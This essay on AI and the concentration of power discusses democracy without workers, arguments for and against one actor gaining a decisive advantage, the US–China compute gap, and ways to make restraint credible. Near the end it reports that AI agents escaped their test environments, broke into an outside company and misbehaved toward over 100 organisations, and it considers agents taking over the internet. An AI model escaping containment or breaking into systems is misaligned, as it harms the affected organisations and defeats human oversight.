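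Hadshar expects rich countries to share a good deal of the wealth from AI among their own citizens, but that would not restore the bargaining power people had as workers and taxpayers. Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Norway has remained a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, but perhaps because its government still needed ordinary taxpayers. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil provides only about 30% of Norway's revenue, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. In a fully automated economy, nearly all revenue would come directly or indirectly from AI.

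People might also fail to notice that they were losing power. The interviewer cited research showing that most people still get their news from mainstream sources and are harder to mislead than many assume, but Hadshar doubts that this will last. Events may move so fast that journalists and judges need AI to decide what deserves their attention, and they could easily miss a slight bias in its choices. AI could also make facts much easier to check, and Hadshar grants that public knowledge may improve overall. But the most powerful companies and governments would still have better models and more data than anyone else.

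The interviewer objected that retired and unemployed people can vote today even though they produce little. Hadshar answered that most of the world does not live in a democracy and that beliefs about who deserves a vote could change quickly. Pensioners may also be protected because they live among workers who can strike and who expect to retire one day, and this protection would disappear if nobody worked. But there may be time to prepare. If AI replaces office workers before robots can replace manual workers, manual workers will have more bargaining power for a while and could use it to strengthen democratic institutions.

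### Whether markets and democracy would adapt

*Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 paper by Goldstein and Salib, argues that Karl Marx identified real trends but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Marx saw that wages were under pressure and that capital and power were becoming concentrated, and he predicted a crisis that would end capitalism. Instead, wages rose, inequality fell and political power spread. Markets created occupations that nobody could have foreseen, and voters built the welfare state. Goldstein and Salib expect markets under democratic government to cope with AI in similarly unpredictable ways.

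William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both of Forethought, fear that whoever first reaches the resources in space will keep them, leaving very few people in control of most of the future. Goldstein and Salib reply that early owners rarely stay dominant. They argue that trade moves resources to those who can make the best use of them, high prices encourage others to invent substitutes, and legislatures can break up monopolies.

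Italy and Germany industrialised and then lost their democracies between the world wars, and foreign armies did much to restore them. Workers in Marx's time and afterwards also had bargaining power that AI might take away. The comparison with Marx is therefore reassuring only if there is some reason to think that democracy would survive when rulers no longer needed workers or feared a revolt.

Goldstein and Salib's discussion of revolt starts from a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In this model, the rich extend the vote to prevent a revolution, rather than to recruit soldiers as in the military explanation for universal suffrage. If revolution became impossible, the rich would lose this reason to share their wealth and power. Goldstein and Salib are unsure that revolution will become impossible, because new technology may give ordinary citizens cheap and powerful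 weapons, and AI systems with goals of their own might come into conflict with rulers and demand a share of the wealth.

Neither cheap weapons nor AI systems that bargain for themselves offer much protection against an AI-enabled coup. Cheap weapons might deter a government, but its own AI could find and disarm the people who had them. AI systems that bargain for themselves are very different from the obedient ones in the coup scenarios, and they would have no particular reason to bargain for humans. The model offers a better reason for hope, which is that citizens of existing democracies already have the vote. Goldstein and Salib write that taking it away requires either the broad consent needed to change a constitution or a coup. This makes a gradual repeal of voting rights unlikely, but it doesn't prevent a coup.

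Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in 2025 that a state living on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Goldstein and Salib have a stronger answer to this argument about workers. They respond that such a state would differ from an oil monarchy, which owns its oil and needs only a few people to extract and sell it. If private citizens owned the AI, the government would depend on them to pay taxes and keep production going. Even if a single company owned all of it, the majority could vote to tax or expropriate the company. A leader who needs about half the electorate to stay in office would spend less by providing things that benefit everyone than by buying each supporter with private favours.

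This partly answers Hadshar's worry about revenue. It does less to address the problem of biased AI systems choosing the candidates, because voters cannot elect someone who is not on the ballot. It also assumes that elections still decide who governs and that companies obey the government. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious way for AI developed in a democracy to lead to a single dominant institution, because elections, rights and separate branches of government exist to prevent that.

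Forethought describes a scenario in which a company has replaced its employees with AI and built a huge network of factories and robots, and the government tries to break it up as a monopoly. The chief executive has the robots build swarms of tiny drones, which neutralise the country's leading officials. Standard Oil had no army to resist its breakup, but a legislature could break up an AI company only if the company did not already control more force than the state.

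## The case for letting one actor gain a decisive advantage, and the replies

A world with many independent powers also contains many people who could cause a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. Some thinkers conclude that only an authority above all of them could prevent one. Others expect AI to make one actor dominant whatever anyone prefers, and want democracies to reach that position before a dictatorship does. People often conflate these arguments, but the first requires more power. An authority that prevents every catastrophe must be able to stop everybody, including its own allies, which is more than a democracy needs to stay ahead of a rival.

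### Catastrophes that divided power cannot prevent

Nick Bostrom set out the *vulnerable world hypothesis* in a 2019 paper of that name. It holds that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and states cannot reliably solve problems that require global cooperation. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction if they could.

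Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with household materials. If one person in a million would do it, that is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. A balance of power among states would not protect against them, because threats of retaliation do not deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom's remedies are policing with enough surveillance to stop almost every attacker in advance, and global governance strong enough to hold states to their agreements. Bostrom leaves open whether any technology would make these measures necessary. Even if one did, no country would have to conquer the rest, since governments could in principle build these institutions by treaty.

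Scott Alexander goes further in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is his name for uncoordinated competition, in which those who sacrifice something valuable for more power gain on those who refuse. Carlsmith's locusts are an extreme case. Alexander admits that a central authority able to coordinate everything risks another Stalin, but he still wants "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". The Gardener would be permanent and face no outside check, which is the most complete dominance any of these writers asks for.

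Yudkowsky asks for less, a single "pivotal act" in which someone uses AI to stop everyone else from building AI that would destroy the world. He thinks this is humanity's only way to survive. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he says he does not advocate this and that it slightly overstates the power required. In principle, the actor could step down afterwards. Carlsmith asks what else an actor that could burn every GPU would be able to do. The actor would also have to keep people from making new GPUs, so the single act would probably turn into permanent enforcement.

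### Getting there before an autocracy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of only months could be decisive if an intelligence explosion is fast, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this family of views the "dominance doctrine". Aschenbrenner wants the United States to gain a decisive advantage mainly as a bargaining position. Once it was clear that America would win, it would offer China a guarantee of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on the spread of superintelligence.

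Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hoped in 2024 for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he favoured a coalition of the United States and its allies with "predominance in powerful AI", able to defend itself and to contain autocracies. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the coalition had become a club of sovereign states that would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny both to outsiders. Any country that met the standards could join, and ideally every country would.

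Such a coalition would have much less control than a singleton, but outsiders might not notice the difference. Amodei himself compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. In February 2026, William MacAskill of Forethought wrote that he also preferred a coalition of democracies to any single actor.

Amodei's main reason is that AI would free dictators from depending on human enforcers, who sometimes refuse to be cruel. He is not confident that nuclear weapons would stop an autocracy with superior AI from conquering others. Its AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. Surveillance and propaganda might also win control of a country without a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. Even if the great powers did balance one another, the world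 could split into autocratic blocs like those in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each safe from its rivals while repressing its own population. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a balance between states to protect pluralism, although containing those blocs would not free the people inside them either.

A lead might also give the leader time to be careful. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that if the United States and China were evenly matched, both would have good economic and military reasons to keep going and almost nothing to slow them down. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, he decided it was time for caution. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes slowing progress in three steps while preserving the American lead. Outside evaluators would work inside each AI company, then companies in democracies would agree on limits,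 and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might gain a decisive advantage without fighting anyone. Tom Davidson set out the economics in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025).

If two economies both grow by 3% a year, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. AI could change this because a country can build AI workers as it builds other machines. A larger economy can build more of them, and some will do research that makes the rest more productive, so its growth rate rises with its size.

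Suppose two economies, of sizes 2 and 1, each grow at a rate proportional to the square of their size. At first, the larger adds four times as much as the smaller, so its percentage growth is twice as fast. The growth equation *dx/dt = kx²* has the solution *1/x(t) = 1/x(0) − kt*, so the reciprocal of each economy's size falls by the same amount in the same time. The reciprocals start at 0.5 and 1. Once both have fallen by 0.4, to 0.1 and 0.6, the economies have reached sizes of 10 and 1.67.

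| | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| After equal exponential growth | 10 | 5 | 2 to 1 |
| After growth proportional to size squared | 10 | 1.67 | 6 to 1 |

Soon afterwards, the formula makes the larger economy infinite, so it can apply only until land, energy or raw materials run short. It also assumes that the smaller economy learns nothing from the larger one. A comment under *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the race to settle space, sums up the argument as applying to an actor that starts with more than half of all resources and does not trade. The threshold matters because the other countries could trade and share inventions among themselves, and if together they were larger than the leader, they would pull away instead. The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so it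 would first have to increase its share considerably or keep the others divided.

Space could supply the resources for a long period of such growth. Some orbits offer five to seven times as much usable solar energy per square metre as the ground, and waste heat would eventually limit industry on Earth. Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, estimate that if the first country there occupied the best orbits and lunar sites, this would add only $49 billion to $73 billion to the cost of a rival's trillion-dollar project. Satellites that shoot down rockets during launch would be far more effective at keeping rivals out, and could cost $150 billion to $390 billion to set up. The United States is already pursuing a similar system, Golden Dome, for missile defence.

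Rivals could respond by launching many rockets at once, destroying the interceptors or threatening war on Earth. Stone and colleagues put the chance that an early lead in space produces a decisive advantage at about 5%. They give 85% to a large lead that a well-resourced follower could still overcome, and 10% to power in space mirroring power on Earth. These figures are judgements, but they come from people who went looking for a route to dominance. In Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), Parrack expects the United States to build the means to lock rivals out but not to use them. The United States could have about 99% of the world's launch capacity once SpaceX's Starship is flying. Others would find it hard to count on such restraint, especially since the United States confirmed in September 2026 that it has weapons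 in orbit (Salter, *The tragedy of the orbital commons*, 2026).

### Months ahead in models, much further ahead in chips

On 3 December 2026, the best AI model that anyone could download was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026), Dan Wang compares laboratories rather than released models and puts the American lead at six to nine months.

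The gap in computing capacity is much wider. Wang puts the American advantage at about seven to one, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, November 2026). China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

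China can be only months behind the United States with a ninth of the chips because building one excellent model requires concentrating many chips in one project, and no American company has anything close to its country's total. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that Google, then probably the American company with the most computing capacity, had only about 15% of the world's advanced supply. China could therefore catch up by pooling its chips. Followers can also steal a leader's model, copy its methods, or train their own systems on its answers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that American export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run.

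Chips matter more once the model exists, because they determine how many copies of it a country can run. Suppose China has one unit of computing capacity and America has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. America then has 8.5 units left to run AI workers and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. More chips also speed up research, though less than proportionally. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the chips of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5.

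A single theft could erase the lead in models, so it is a poor foundation for lasting dominance. The lead in chips is a better one because rivals can't quickly copy a factory, but it also weakens the case for racing. Parrack concludes that the United States could slow its AI research, improve its security and still keep its real advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that either lead would easily become military domination, which also depends heavily on manufacturing, energy, minerals and allies.

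### The record of those who sought total control

In *When "yang" goes wrong*, Carlsmith examines the attitude behind the Gardener using the Chinese terms *yang*, for active control, and *yin*, for letting things be. People who trust neither nature nor competition easily conclude that they must control everything. Stalin is the obvious warning, but Carlsmith also mentions planned economies, perfectly designed cities and attempts to re-engineer ecosystems.

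Someone might reply that these planners failed because they knew too little, and that superintelligence would fix this. Carlsmith accepts that greater knowledge would weaken some of the old reasons for caution, but it would not remove those that concern motives. Many people want power for its own sake, and people who get it find ways to justify what they do with it. People have long claimed to seek power only to do good, and individual rights, open societies and checks and balances exist partly because of such claims. Carlsmith thinks these lessons become hard to see when one pictures the world as a contest between abstract agents, each with certain values and a certain amount of power.

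If every capable agent would like to rule the universe, fear of AI looks oddly selective, because the only thing wrong with a power-hungry AI is its values, and the humans who oppose it want the same power. Carlsmith doubts that every capable agent wants to rule. An agent that gains little from extra resources, or cares only about the next few decades, has much less reason to seek total power. Accepting power that came free of ethical problems is also very different from trying to become a dictator. If many powerful agents would settle for less, there is less reason to believe that somebody is bound to win.

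Carlsmith does not claim to have answered Bostrom, who defines a vulnerable world as one where disaster follows unless somebody imposes more control. Carlsmith leaves open which threats would justify which risks of tyranny. But the history of tyranny is at least a reason to demand strong evidence that a particular technology makes the world vulnerable before giving anyone the power to police it.

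### Who controls the winner

Amodei himself makes much of the case against trusting a victorious democracy. He ranks democracies with strong AI second among the actors most likely to misuse advanced AI, after the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies fourth. He mainly fears that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button" for a democracy's usual safeguards to work. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He would ban domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and might let a court or legal panel switch them off.

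The danger is greatest in the country that wins, because anyone who seized power there would have no foreign rivals to fear. Amadori and colleagues note that the winner of an AI race might not remain internally stable. V-Dem recorded a weakening of legislative constraints in the United States, so this concern is more than theoretical.

A coalition should be harder to capture than a single country, because plotters would need to control several governments. But this protection depends on members having their own chips and armed forces. If nearly all the coalition's computing capacity were in the United States, whoever captured the American government would also control the coalition.

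### Rivals who may not wait

Countries that expect to lose their independence have a reason to attack while they still can. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for a country's use of a decisive advantage to threaten another's survival, and study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not do this. They identify two difficulties:

- *Power shift.* A promise made today has to hold when America is far stronger. States often keep public promises because breaking them damages their reputation, but a country that dominated everyone would hardly need a good reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary either. An aggressive government could therefore promise restraint, wait until it had the advantage and then break its word.
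- *Type shift.* A government that sincerely promises restraint may change its mind or lose an election. Rivals may also suspect that great power will corrupt whoever holds it.

Besides giving itself strong reasons to keep its promises, the United States could make it difficult or impossible to trample on other countries. It could use hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities, or require a model to respect other countries' sovereignty in its specification, the document that describes how it should behave. Patell and Guest think such measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use that advantage.

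Real rivals are less certain that they would be dominated, which makes them easier to reassure. Suppose China saw a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would gain one if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to trample China. The overall chance would be 12.5%. If credible restraint cut the last figure to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 5%, which might be low enough that China would not risk nuclear war to prevent it. These numbers are only illustrative, and researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. The United States showed similar restraint at some points in the Cold War, when it arranged its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to be able to win a nuclear war.

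Aschenbrenner's bargain looks weak because the United States would offer it to China only once an American win was certain. China would therefore have to refrain from attacking while an attack might still work. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow its AI development under a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use pressure to get a mutual deal instead.

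The time needed to make superintelligence safe supports the same conclusion. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that this will take many years of slower progress, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause research at once and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Parrack and Lifland can both be right, because America could slow down for a while and keep its lead, but lose it by pausing alone for many years.

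### The dangers of spreading AI widely

Those who want power kept divided must still address the risks that worried Bostrom. If many developers can build dangerous systems, the most careless one can endanger everybody. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned than these, could take over the whole internet. Downloadable models are only about three months behind, so many other people would soon have similar capabilities, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

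The same difficulty would arise in space. Forethought's *a nightwatchman on every probe* considers a free-for-all in which anyone may keep whatever they can grab and defend. This could set off the wasteful race that Carlsmith describes, although nobody knows how much it would waste. One reckless civilisation might also be able to destroy all the others within reach, though the physics is uncertain. Preventing either would require rules that somebody could enforce over enormous distances.

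A few rules could be enforced without giving one actor control of the world. Several governments could jointly run inspections, with authority over only the largest data centres, and each could keep enough strength to resist the others if they abused the arrangement. This is most practical while dangerous AI needs huge numbers of chips, which are hard to hide. If small groups could one day build such systems on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to look almost everywhere, and their agency would begin to resemble the Gardener.
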